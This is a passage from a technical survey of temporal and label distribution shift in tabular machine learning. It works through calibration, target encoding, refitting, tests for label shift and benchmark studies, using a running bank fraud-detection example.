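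Older data can be given gradually less weight instead of being dropped at a cutoff. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives past periods a mixture of equal weights, exponentially declining weights and extra weight on the latest data, and estimates the mixture proportions from the data. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelet denoising, a signal-processing method, to achieve optimal error rates without an explicit window.

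### Encodings that follow the calendar

A time-aware encoder computes each row's code only from labels that were available at the time of that row. Like the ordered statistics in CatBoost, it keeps a row's own label out of its code, but it uses the real order of events instead of a random one. It is also safe to keep updating the codes after deployment, because the model was trained on codes that changed over time.

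Pinchuk (2025), in *Time Aggregation Features for XGBoost Models*, tested such codes on Avazu, a public log of ten days of mobile advertising in October 2014. The task is to predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement. In the baseline, target codes for 21 columns used all labels from earlier hours. Pinchuk then added features for four of these columns (device, internet address, app and site), consisting of the number of recent impressions and a smoothed click rate,

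(clicks + 1) / (impressions + 11),

over the last 1, 6, 24, 48 and 168 hours. An impression is one showing of an advertisement.

These features raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.748 on one test day and from 0.744 to 0.752 on another. Adding a window over the last 50 impressions added another 0.0003 and 0.0005. Leaving out the most recent hour or splitting the history into separate intervals made the results worse. Target codes still contributed a lot, and a model with only the recent features did much worse. But the recent features covered only four columns, so this does not prove that long histories are better than short ones.

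The small gain from the last 50 impressions is consistent with the window formula. A window with a fixed number of hours gives a busy site far more rows than a quiet one, while a window with a fixed number of impressions gives both the same number. Under the random walk, the ideal number of rows grows with the square root of n, which is between these two.

In *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation*, Kim and Lee (2023) describe a model that finished ninth in a 2023 competition to predict app installations. They too found that a medium window worked best. They replaced each category with its number of occurrences, and counts from the previous week did better than counts from the previous day or from all earlier days. They fitted their target encoder on data up to the day before each prediction.

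### How much fresh data a calibrator needs

Refitting only a calibrator takes much less computation than refitting the whole model, but it can make the predictions worse. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three models on five days of the Avazu log and tested them on the following four days, then repeated this with all dates one day later. Liu kept the model and its encoder, a fixed vocabulary of categories, frozen. Each day, Liu fitted a new calibrator on the most recent hours, using either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

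Liu measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted and actual click rates over 15 bins of predictions. With six hours of fresh data, recalibration cut this error by up to 61%, but it increased the error in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed. In the worst case, the error more than doubled. The table covers the 36 cases that allow a fair comparison between different amounts of data.

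| Fresh data | Median impressions | Cases made worse (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 15–18 |
| 3 hours | 280,000 | 16–20 |
| 6 hours | 740,000 | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9–11 |

The time span mattered more than the number of rows. When Liu sampled only one hour's worth of rows from across the 12 hours, the sample kept 88% of the full 12-hour window's advantage over the single hour. Sampling noise was minor, since even 93,000 impressions are enough to estimate a 17% click rate to within about 0.12 percentage points. But the model's average error could change by a percentage point from one evening to the next day. In the worst case, the model predicted 0.7 points too low during the six fitting hours and 0.3 points too high the next day, so the calibrator raised predictions that were already too high.

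Liu suggests that the number of distinct hours may limit precision more than the number of impressions. This limit corresponds to the term v/w in the formula for bounded fluctuations. Liu's suggestion does not explain why 24 hours did worse than 12, and Liu could not separate the age of the data from the time of day.

Liu found no reliable way to predict harm. Calibration error during the fitting hours correlated at only 0.39 with error on the following day, and recalibrating only when the fitting-hours error was high did not help on the second set of dates. In a simulated auction, recalibration changed profits by between −0.21% and +0.26%. The results come from the same ten days of advertising that Pinchuk used, so the 12-hour figure is not a general recommendation.

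### Which rows to hold back, and how often to refit

Analysts often reserve the newest rows for validation, so the model trains on older data than necessary. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that training on data up to the deployment date improved the performance of three neural models by 1.62% on average. Choosing a validation period as far from the training data as the deployment period was added another 0.59%.

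They recommend validating on the oldest rows instead, with a similar gap in time. Over eleven kinds of model, this improved performance by 2.18% on average compared with validating on the newest rows. A random split improved it by 2.17%, but raised the standard deviation of the results by 154%, compared with 17% for validating on the oldest rows. Validating on the oldest rows assumes that the data change about as much going backward in time as going forward, which was less accurate for data sets with unevenly spaced observations.

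*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) describes another way to free the newest rows for training. The analyst trains the model on h consecutive periods, tests it on the next m, and repeats this along the whole record, moving forward one period at a time. With ten periods, h = 3 and m = 2, there are six such tests. The analyst uses them to choose the model's settings, then refits it on the last three periods. The bank could choose its window length by repeating the tests with different values of h.

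How often to refit depends on the cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimize

α · (number of refits) + the sum of the error rates over all periods,

where α is the cost of one refit relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. If L is the most by which the error rates of two successive models can differ on the same data, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) refits. With T = 8, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, this is 0.93, so the bank should not refit at all.

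Methods that refit whenever they detect a shift ignore this cost. On Australian electricity data, a common drift detector triggered about one refit on average, whatever the cost. In hindsight, the best number of refits averaged 0 when the cost was high (α = 0.9) and 5.6 when it was low (α = 0.1). Regol and colleagues instead forecast the accuracy of current and future models from a handful of past ones. Their method averaged 0.1 refits at the high cost and 2.5 at the low cost, so it responded to the cost but still refitted too rarely when the cost was low.

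### When separately fitted parts get out of step

Refitting a target encoder involves little more than counting labels. But the bank's system also has a predictor, a calibrator and a decision threshold, which all depend on the meaning of the old codes. Suppose the predictor uses the code directly as the probability of fraud, and a pure target shift raises the fraud rate from 10% to 30%. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the two merchant categories.

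| What the bank updates | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Only the encoder | 0.5625 | 0.176 |
| Only the correction for class proportions | 0.5625 | 0.176 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Either refitting the code or correcting for class proportions gives the true rates on its own. The refitted code for A already reflects the higher fraud rate, with odds of 9/7. If the bank then applies the correction too, it multiplies these odds by 27/7 again, and the probability rises to 0.83. The average prediction becomes 57%, almost twice the actual fraud rate.

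Estimating the fraud rate automatically can make this worse. If the bank runs the EM procedure on the refitted codes but starts from the old rate of 10%, the estimate rises to 30%, then 57%, then 79%, and eventually approaches 100%. Starting instead from the average score on labelled rows from the new period, in line with Alexandari and colleagues' advice, keeps the estimate at 30%.

The bank can avoid correcting twice by calculating the prior ratios from the data that produced the current codes. Suppose it refits the encoder on a window with equal numbers of payments from before and after the shift. The fraud rate in the window is 20%, and A's code is 0.43. The remaining correction, from 20% to 30%, multiplies the odds by 12/7 instead of 27/7 and gives 0.5625 again.

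A calibrator or a threshold can cause the same error even if nobody applies an explicit correction. A calibrator fitted on recent payments while the codes were out of date would have learned to add 1.35 to the log-odds. If another team refits the encoder, the old calibrator still adds 1.35, and A again gets 0.83. If the bank had lowered its blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.21 to suit the old codes, it would block payments with only a 21% chance of fraud after the refit.

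With a decision tree, refitting the encoder can make the predictions worse even without a second correction. The bank's tree splits at a code of 0.15, which separated the old codes of 0.25 and 0.053. After the target shift, the new codes are 0.5625 and 0.176, so the tree puts all payments in the high-risk branch. After the conditional shift, they are 0.069 and 0.113, so it puts them all in the low-risk branch. The new codes are correct in both cases, but the tree's split no longer separates the categories.

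Weight of evidence makes it easier to decide which parts of the model to update. After a target shift, the bank needs to correct the intercept exactly once, whether or not it refits the codes. After the conditional shift, the model gives the true fraud rates with refitted codes and the old coefficient and intercept. In a model with several features, the coefficients may also need refitting, because the features may overlap differently after the shift.

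Changing one part generally requires refitting, or at least checking, everything that uses its output. The encoder comes first, then the predictor, the calibrator and the threshold. Setting aside labelled rows for the calibrator conflicts with the advice to train on the newest data, especially if labels are scarce.

### Refitting the last stage, the whole pipeline or neither

Refitting only the last stage keeps the parts consistent, because no other stage depends on it. It can also correct for the bank's conditional shift. If the tree keeps the old codes and its split at 0.15 but relearns the fraud rate in each leaf, it predicts 0.069 for A and 0.113 for B. Isotonic regression on the old codes can't reverse the order of the scores, so at best it assigns both categories the overall rate of 0.10.

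Even a flexible last stage can't separate merchants that share an old code. An encoder that preserves more detail gives the last stage more information to use. This may help explain why 32 rows were useful to Zeng and colleagues, whose frozen language model received each person's full record.

Refitting the whole pipeline removes this limit, but it requires enough new labels for every category. At 100 labels per merchant, a table of 1,000 merchants requires 100,000 labelled payments, and many merchants may not have 100 recent ones.

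A tabular foundation model avoids separate refits. It is a neural network pretrained on many tables, most of them synthetic. Its input is a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the new rows to classify. It infers the relation between features and labels at each call without changing its weights, so the bank can update it by replacing old rows in the context with newly labelled ones.

In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on contexts that combine data from different conditions. They started with a synthetic table and created up to three variants through target shift, covariate shift, conditional shift or changes in how some features are generated. Half of the training tasks mixed rows from these variants without labels showing which variant each row came from. On eleven collections of standard test data, TAFFY had the best average rank. In a separate comparison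 with four other models, the mixed contexts improved its average rank from 2.40 to 2.17.

These tests do not measure how well TAFFY handles drift. In its training tasks, the labelled rows and the rows to classify come from the same mixture of conditions. If fraud moves to new merchants, the model still needs labelled examples from after the move.

*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis et al., 2026) tested other models of this kind on nine data streams in which each row's label arrived after the prediction. The best one, TabFM, kept the most recent labelled rows as its context and averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the best method that was not a foundation model. More elaborate rules for choosing which rows to keep made almost no difference when labels arrived immediately.

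Frequent context updates mattered much more on some streams than on others. When the task was to identify which of ten households electricity readings came from, a model called TabICL was 90.6% accurate with its context updated after every row, 87.5% with an update every 100 rows, and 71.0% with an update every 1,000. On daily weather data, less frequent updates lowered its accuracy only from 81.8% to 80.8%. On a stream with sudden changes, 500 rows of context worked slightly better than 1,000, as expected from the window trade-off.

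These models are slow because they process the whole context again for every prediction. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per row on a graphics processor, while a good conventional ensemble took about 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Late labels reduced every method's accuracy. TabFM still had the highest average accuracy at every delay, but a method that selected informative older rows did better on the household readings with the longest delay.

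A foundation model can also receive mismatched codes if its input includes columns from a separate encoder. *StreamTab* (2026), which predicts future interactions between pairs such as users and products, updates both its summary statistics and its labelled context as new interactions arrive. If the bank gave a model old payments with A coded as 0.25 and new payments with A coded as 0.5625, nothing in the input would show that both codes refer to the same merchants. It would be safer to recode the whole context with the new table, leaving each labelled row's own label out of its code, or to give the model the original category.

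## Can the two shifts be told apart without labels?

The right treatment for the bank's encoder depends on which shift has occurred, but the bank has to choose one before new labels arrive. Suppose it can see only that merchant category A's share of payments has risen from 24% to 32%. The target shift from the earlier example, in which fraud rises to 30%, would produce this change. So would a conditional shift in which fraud stays at 10% and fraudsters use the same merchants as before, but honest customers make 28.9% of their payments in A instead of 20%. A covariate shift, in which A attracts more business at an unchanged fraud rate, could also produce it.

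| Explanation | Share of payments in A | Overall fraud rate | True rate in A | True rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target shift | 32% | 30% | 0.5625 | 0.176 |
| Conditional shift | 32% | 10% | 0.1875 | 0.059 |
| Covariate shift | 32% | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.053 |

The confusion-matrix estimate uses only the 32% from the new payments, so it gives a fraud rate of 30% in all three cases. If the bank corrects for target shift when the shift is really conditional, it predicts three times the true fraud rate in A. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the bank would block every payment in A, although 81% of them are legitimate. Collecting more unlabelled payments would only make the estimate of the 32% more precise.

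There are other possible explanations besides these three. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that labels can change arbitrarily even when the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that analysts cannot verify assumptions such as covariate shift or target shift without labels from the new data. Analysts can sometimes refute these assumptions without those labels, though.

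### What the inputs can rule out

Under target shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions. With two categories, this only requires A's share to lie between 20% and 60%. If the share fell to 15%, the flag equation would give a fraud rate of −12.5%, and the bank would know that target shift alone could not explain the change. Within the range, the bank needs its one observed share to calculate the fraud rate, so it has no other observation with which to test for target shift.

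A third category provides a check. Suppose the bank splits B into B1, with 30% of frauds and 40% of legitimate payments, and B2, with 10% of frauds and 40% of legitimate payments. If the new fraud rate is q, target shift requires these shares:

- A: 0.2 + 0.4q
- B1: 0.4 − 0.1q
- B2: 0.4 − 0.3q

If the new shares are 32%, 37% and 31%, the mixture fits. A's share gives q = 0.30, and that value predicts the other two shares exactly.

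If the new shares are 32%, 31% and 37%, no value of q fits. The closest is about 0.253, which gives 30.1%, 37.5% and 32.4%. In a sample of 1,000 payments, the chi-square statistic for the mismatch is about 19, and under target shift it would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. This test treats the old class-conditional shares as exact, so a bank that had estimated them from 100 frauds would also have to allow for the error in those estimates. The new shares would arise if fraud stayed at 10% and some honest customers moved from B1 to A.

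Lipton and colleagues suggest a version of this test for any kind of feature. The analyst weights the training rows by the estimated prior ratios and measures the kernel distance between them and the new rows. Under target shift, that distance should be no larger than sampling error and the error in the ratios can explain. Sometimes the shape of the data is enough to rule out target shift. Tasche notes that if a reading is normally distributed in each of N classes, no mixture of those classes can have N + 1 peaks, so three peaks in the bank's sensor readings would rule it out.

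Another test from Lipton and colleagues, easily mistaken for this one, compares the distribution of the model's predictions before and after a suspected shift. On handwritten digits, it detected a partly removed class more reliably than a kernel comparison of the images. But a conditional shift can also trigger it, so a positive result shows a change in label proportions only if the target shift assumption already holds.

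A frozen encoder preserves target shift, so if the encoded data fail the mixture test, target shift is ruled out in the raw data too. A pass is weaker evidence, and an encoder that gave B1 and B2 the same code would make the check impossible. As with calibration, the training side of the comparison should use held-back rows.

### Why a pass does not prove target shift

The shares that fit the mixture, 32%, 37% and 31%, also fit a conditional shift. If fraud is still 10% of payments, frauds account for 6, 3 and 1 percentage points of these shares, and legitimate payments for the other 26, 34 and 30. Honest customers would then make 28.9% of their payments in A, 37.8% in B1 and 33.3% in B2. This would happen if two in nine honest customers started to choose merchants the way fraudsters do. A's true fraud rate would be 0.1875, and the test would still pass perfectly.

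More columns make an accidental fit less likely, but they don't help if those customers resemble fraudsters in every feature. In that case, 30% of the new payments look like the old frauds and 70% like the old legitimate payments, exactly as under the target shift. The reverse case is a realistic danger for a bank. If half the fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers perfectly, the inputs look as though fraud has fallen from 10% to 5%.

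### Broader assumptions

An analyst who cannot choose between target shift and covariate shift might assume factorizable joint shift, which combines the two. For the bank, the log-odds of fraud would then move by the same constant in every category, while the categories' shares of payments could change in any way. The analyst can estimate the shares from the unlabelled payments but not the constant, so A's fraud rate could still be anything between 0 and 1.

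*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes two ways to settle the matter. One is to learn the overall label proportions from another source. If total customer claims showed that 19.6% of payments were fraudulent, the odds of fraud must have doubled in both categories, which gives rates of 0.40 in A and 0.10 in B. The other is to assume values for the undetermined constants, and the natural choice leads back to the maximum-likelihood equations for target shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* therefore urges caution about joint importance aligning, a method that seemed to adapt to covariate shift, target shift or a combination of the two without requiring users to choose between them in advance.

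*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) uses a narrower assumption, that all class-conditional densities change by the same function of the features. This assumption perfectly fits the shares that ruled out target shift (32%, 31% and 37%), but it gives a fraud rate of about 25%, when the true rate in that example was still 10%. It does not improve the predictions either. Tasche shows that the corrected probabilities under this kind of shift are the same as under a target shift with the same label proportions. For A, both are about 0.50, while the true probability is 0.1875.

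When labels are numerical, more than one label distribution can fit the unlabelled data, even when target shift is the right assumption. In one of Tasche's examples, the label follows a standard normal distribution in the training data and the only feature has two categories. The first category's share rises from 16% to 40%. Tasche ran the EM algorithm from three different starting distributions for the label, and each run reproduced the 40% almost exactly. But the three estimated label distributions clearly differed, because a single observed share cannot determine a whole distribution. Starting from the training distribution is an obvious convention, but the data provide no evidence for choosing it over the others.

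Chen and colleagues use a more informative restriction, sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together, but the remaining features keep their distribution given the labels and the changed features. The bank's sensor reading can then distinguish the two shifts. If readings above 60 still occur in 84% of frauds and 16% of legitimate payments in each category, 54% of A's payments should have them under the target shift, but only 29% under the conditional shift.

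This works only if the bank knows that the merchant column changed and the sensor did not. Chen and colleagues prove when the data are enough to determine this too. Two explanations may attribute the shift to different features, so there must be other features that are unchanged under both, and these must distinguish the labels well enough. If an explanation may involve more than half of the features, there may be none left for testing one explanation against the other. The bank already has none left, because it has only a merchant category and a sensor reading, and either could have changed.

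### Knowledge of how the data arose

The causal direction can help in choosing between covariate shift and target shift, but it can mislead, depending on how cases enter the data. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, give the example of patients who go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. The disease causes the symptoms, but selection by symptoms changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so the clinics differ by a covariate shift.

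The same could happen to the bank. If A grew because the bank signed a contract to process more of those merchants' ordinary payments, the old fraud rates may still hold and the target codes may need no correction. A holiday season is harder to classify because it may change both where people shop and how many cards thieves steal. Lipton and colleagues note that neither covariate shift nor target shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the features and the label.

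Several labelled data sets can replace some of this background knowledge. Zhang, Gong and colleagues treat them as draws from a common "mother distribution" and learn a graph that records which parts of the joint distribution vary between them. They then use the new inputs to infer the current state of those parts. If fraud rates had differed between countries while fraudsters everywhere favoured the same merchants, a target shift would be a reasonable first guess for the next country, although that country could differ in a way that none of the earlier ones did.

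### What a few labels can settle

A small number of labels can decide whether a specific correction is better than none. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, proposes a sequential test for this. The analyst fixes the correction in advance and computes, for each new labelled case, the ratio

(corrected probability of the observed label) / (original probability of the observed label).

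Under the bank's proposed correction to a 30% fraud rate, a fraud in A has a ratio of 0.5625/0.25 = 2.25, and a legitimate payment in A has a ratio of 0.4375/0.75 ≈ 0.58. In B, the ratios are 3.35 and 0.87. The bank multiplies the ratios together as labels arrive and accepts the correction if the product exceeds 20. If the original probabilities are still right, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 1/20, however often the bank checks.

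If the target shift is real, the expected number of labels is roughly log(20) divided by the average logarithm of the ratio, or about 22 randomly chosen payments. The test also lets the analyst choose which cases to label, and labelling only payments in A would reduce the number to about 14. Under the conditional shift in the first table, the product tends to shrink rather than grow.

The bank accepts the correction when the corrected model predicts the new labels better than the original, which can also happen under other shifts. Suppose fraud rises to 0.5625 in A and stays at 0.053 in B, which is not a target shift. With labels from A alone, the bank would accept the correction as quickly as before, although it is wrong for B. With a random sample, it would still accept the correction after about 130 labels. To distinguish the shifts, the bank has to look at each category separately.

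Choi tested the method on simulated regression problems. With no shift, it gave a false alarm in 3.25% of runs of 200 observations. When the average label had moved by one standard deviation, it confirmed the correction within 50 observations in 96.3% of runs, compared with 99.3% for a test that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee depends on the original probabilities being accurate. When the true variance was twice the model's value, false alarms rose to 36.45%. Overconfident fraud codes could cause false alarms at the bank in the same way.

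Finding out how each class has changed takes many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. For each class, the set should contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. Its size depends on one threshold per class, and the right threshold depends on how the model scores new cases of that class.

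They construct two deployment distributions that have identical inputs but require different thresholds. No method without new labels can tell them apart, so if it is to be reliable under both, it must return unnecessarily large sets under one of them. With K classes and a tolerance of ε for each threshold, the number of labels required in the worst case grows in proportion to

K · log K / ε²,

so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. The researchers also give the smallest number m per class at which their procedure can set any useful threshold. For 90% coverage and 95% confidence in all classes at once, m must satisfy

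0.9^m ≤ 0.05 / (2K).

With the bank's two classes, that is 42 labels per class. At a fraud rate of 10%, the bank would have to label about 420 randomly chosen payments to find 42 frauds.

On recordings of 60 human actions, the minimum was 74 labels per action, and even with 149 the prediction sets were 2.25 times as large as those from ordinary calibration without the joint guarantee. Thresholds from the training data sometimes helped without any new labels. For people the model had not seen before, using a separate threshold for each action raised coverage of the worst-covered action from 70% to 77%. But on a data set recorded with different sensors, average coverage was only about 50%, and the worst-covered action was almost never in the set. The impossibility result does not apply if the shift has a known structure. For example, under pure target shift, the old thresholds for each class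 remain valid.

### A class that cannot occur

So far, the training and deployment data have used the same labels with the same meanings. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the labels differed. They trained a classifier on gene expression in 958 patients from the METABRIC cohort, which divides breast tumours into six subtypes. They applied it to two cohorts, TCGA-BRCA and GSE21653, whose labels follow a standard with only five. The missing subtype, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training data.

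The classifier nevertheless called 75 of the 987 TCGA-BRCA tumours claudin-low, and all 75 counted as errors. EM should ideally have reduced the estimated share of this subtype to zero, but the estimate settled at 7.5% for TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% for GSE21653. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | TCGA-BRCA | GSE21653 |
|---|---|---|
| Original predictions, six classes | 73.8 | 63.2 |
| EM, six classes | 76.0 | 68.4 |
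| Original predictions, five classes | 79.7 | 68.4 |
| EM, five classes | 80.7 | 74.1 |

Removing claudin-low from the list of allowed answers required knowledge of the labelling standard but no retraining or new labels. On TCGA-BRCA, this improved accuracy more than EM did.

EM's estimate may have been roughly right about the tumours themselves. A labelling standard does not change biology, so tumours that would have been labelled claudin-low in METABRIC probably occur in the new cohorts under other labels. In a subset of 694 TCGA-BRCA patients, the classifier identified 64 tumours as claudin-low, 31 of which were labelled "basal-like". The new basal-like class therefore seems to include tumours that the old one excluded, which changes P(X|Y) for that label. A mixture with a claudin-low component can fit such data well, and the inputs don't show which label the new standard gives those tumours.

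The preprocessing may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues rescaled each gene by its rank within each cohort, which is a form of re-estimation. The most common subtype, luminal A, made up 36% of the training data and 51% of TCGA-BRCA, so ranking within cohorts could have turned part of that target shift into a conditional one.

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect absent classes automatically in 720 simulated cohorts. A simple rule based on the EM estimates did best, identifying exactly the right set of absent classes in 55% of the cohorts. Its F1 score on cohorts that lacked a class was 0.995 when nothing else had shifted, but fell as low as 0.543 when both the inputs and the class proportions had changed. A more elaborate method, which compared statistical models with different sets of classes, wrongly reported a missing class in 27 of 30 cohorts that contained all six classes.

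Merged labels were harder to notice than missing ones. When the simulated standard recorded luminal B tumours as luminal A, uncorrected accuracy was still 79.4%, high enough to give little sign of a problem. Knowing the right list of labels would have raised it by 12 points. Liu and colleagues recommend taking that list from the new cohort's documentation instead of inferring it from predictions.

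## Which shift does the damage in real data?

The bank often can't tell from unlabelled payments which shift has occurred, so it would help to know which one usually makes models worse. Two large studies of tabular data from 2023 seem to disagree. One reported that models lost more accuracy when label proportions changed more, and the other traced most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(Y|X). The choice of metric matters when comparing these results.

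### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Suppose the bank treats its frozen target codes as fraud probabilities and blocks payments whose code is above 0.5. AUC measures only ranking and counts a tied pair as half correct.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Average predicted fraud rate | Actual fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90% | 0.70 | 10% | 10% |
| Target shift | 70% | 0.70 | 11.6% | 30% |
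| Conditional shift | 90% | 0.45 | 11.0% | 10% |

Both codes are below 0.5, so the bank blocks nothing and its accuracy is the share of legitimate payments. Accuracy falls by 20 points under the target shift and not at all under the conditional shift, which reverses the ranking of the merchants. AUC falls only under the conditional shift, because class proportions don't affect it. The average prediction again reveals only the target shift.

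For any frozen classifier, overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy within each class, weighted by the class shares. With two classes, a pure target shift therefore changes accuracy by

(change in the share of class 1) · (accuracy on class 1 − accuracy on class 0).

The change in accuracy can never exceed the change in the share.

Some of the lost accuracy also cannot be recovered. With correct probabilities after the target shift, the bank would block every payment in merchant category A, but its accuracy would rise only from 70% to 74%. The other 16 points are lost because fraud is harder to predict when the classes are more balanced.

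### Label proportions in TableShift

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes/no prediction tasks from surveys, hospital records, loans and schools. For each task, they set aside one kind of case, such as people from another region, as deployment data. They tuned 19 methods on the training data alone and compared their accuracy on new rows from both the training and deployment groups.

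The change in labels was measured as the squared difference between the shares of positive labels in the training and deployment data. This measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the loss of accuracy. Together with accuracy on data like the training data, it explained more than 99% of the variation in deployment accuracy. The table shows the best boosted-tree model's loss of accuracy on seven of the tasks.

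| Task | What differs in deployment | Change in label share (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 41 | 14.5 |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | External credit score | 31 | 22.6 |
| Pupils' next answer | School | 26 | 34.5 |
| College completion | Type of institution | 18 | 11.2 |
| Diabetes | Race | 18 | 4.5 |
| Childhood lead | Household poverty | 5.1 | 5.1 |
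| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.9 | 6.3 |

The correlation depends on a few tasks. For the best boosted-tree models, it is 0.64 over all 15 tasks but only about 0.2 over the ten where the label share changed by less than 8 points.

The formula for accuracy also rules out target shift as the only cause of the drop in accuracy on pupils' answers and deaths in intensive care, because accuracy fell by more than the label share changed in both cases.

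On the childhood lead task, the two numbers are equal. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later found that XGBoost and CatBoost both had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% on this task's deployment data, the same as a model that gives every child the same answer. The accuracy of such a model falls by exactly the increase in the rarer label's share, whatever happens to the features.

A change in label proportions can also result from another shift. For the HELOC task, Gardner and colleagues trained on applicants with high external credit scores and tested on those with low scores. Selecting rows by a feature leaves P(Y|X) unchanged if the model sees that feature, so this may be a covariate shift that also changed the share of borrowers who repay. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y). They caution that their measures cannot identify which shift caused a drop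 in performance.

They found no clear link between accuracy loss and their measure of change in P(Y|X). But this measure compares a neural network's internal activations on the two data sets. Activations depend only on the inputs, so the measure can't detect when the same inputs have different labels. It has a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of change in P(X), but that figure depends heavily on two intensive-care tasks. Both have values in the tens of billions on both measures, while no other task reaches 14 million on either.

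The choice of tasks may have strengthened the link with label proportions. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant loss of accuracy, and they chose the split with the largest loss where several were plausible. Accuracy is sensitive to label proportions, so this procedure could favour tasks whose label proportions changed a lot.

### Changes in P(Y|X) between places

Also in 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five data sets of census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They studied 169 pairs of training and deployment data, mostly from different states or cities, for which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. To divide each loss into parts, they used a method called DISDE:

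1. Construct a shared distribution of inputs that gives most weight to cases common in both data sets.
2. Calculate the model's error on these shared inputs, once with the training data's relation between inputs and labels and once with the deployment data's. The difference is the part due to P(Y|X).
3. Attribute the rest of the loss to the change in P(X).

In 87.2% of the pairs, P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss. The table shows results for XGBoost on selected pairs.

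| Data | Loss of accuracy (points) | Part due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
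| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last pair artificially, by sampling people of different ages within California.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the pattern. People with the same census record may earn different amounts in two states because of local conditions the record omits. Zeng and colleagues give the same explanation and contrast tables with images, which people would label the same way almost anywhere.

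An encoder can create this problem by discarding information, as in the earlier example of electronics shops growing within merchant category A. DISDE could attribute the same loss to a shift in P(X) when run on the raw features and to a shift in P(Y|X) when run on the encoded ones.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than standard ones.

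### How far the two studies disagree

Target shift changes P(Y|X) through Bayes' rule, so both studies could be describing the same event. In the bank example, pure target shift lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. DISDE's shared distribution places about 28% of payments in A and the rest in B. On these payments, the error is 10.7% at the old fraud rates and 28.3% at the new ones. DISDE therefore attributes 17.6 of the 20 lost points, or 88%, to P(Y|X), although P(X|Y) has not changed. Gardner and colleagues would record this shift as a large change in label proportions.

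The studies also seem to disagree about whether models that do well on training data do well after a shift, but they measured this differently. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies when they pooled 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others both before and after the shift. Liu and colleagues compared models on one task at a time and found that, for the pairs in the table above, one accuracy explained as little as 4% of the variance in the other.

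Accuracy can also mislead in such comparisons. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou et al., 2025) turned census rows into text and encoded them with language models. Many classifiers trained on these encodings predicted the same label for every row, and these failures artificially strengthened the correlation between the two accuracies.

Neither study measures how much of the change in P(Y|X) is the uniform change in log-odds that target shift produces and how much varies between groups of cases. A new intercept corrects only the uniform part.

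### What AdapTable gains

If changed label proportions cause much of the damage, correcting for them should help. AdapTable estimates the label proportions in each batch of unlabelled rows and adjusts the model's probabilities by the ratio of these estimates to the training proportions. Before doing so, it calibrates the predictions with a neural network that accounts for how each column has shifted. It then averages the adjusted and unadjusted probabilities, in case the estimate is wrong.

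Kim and colleagues tested it on six TableShift data sets. The table gives results for CatBoost in percent. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the two classes.

| Data | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, AdapTable | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, AdapTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 65.4 | 65.5 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| Voting | 80.4 | 79.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 63.4 | 65.4 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
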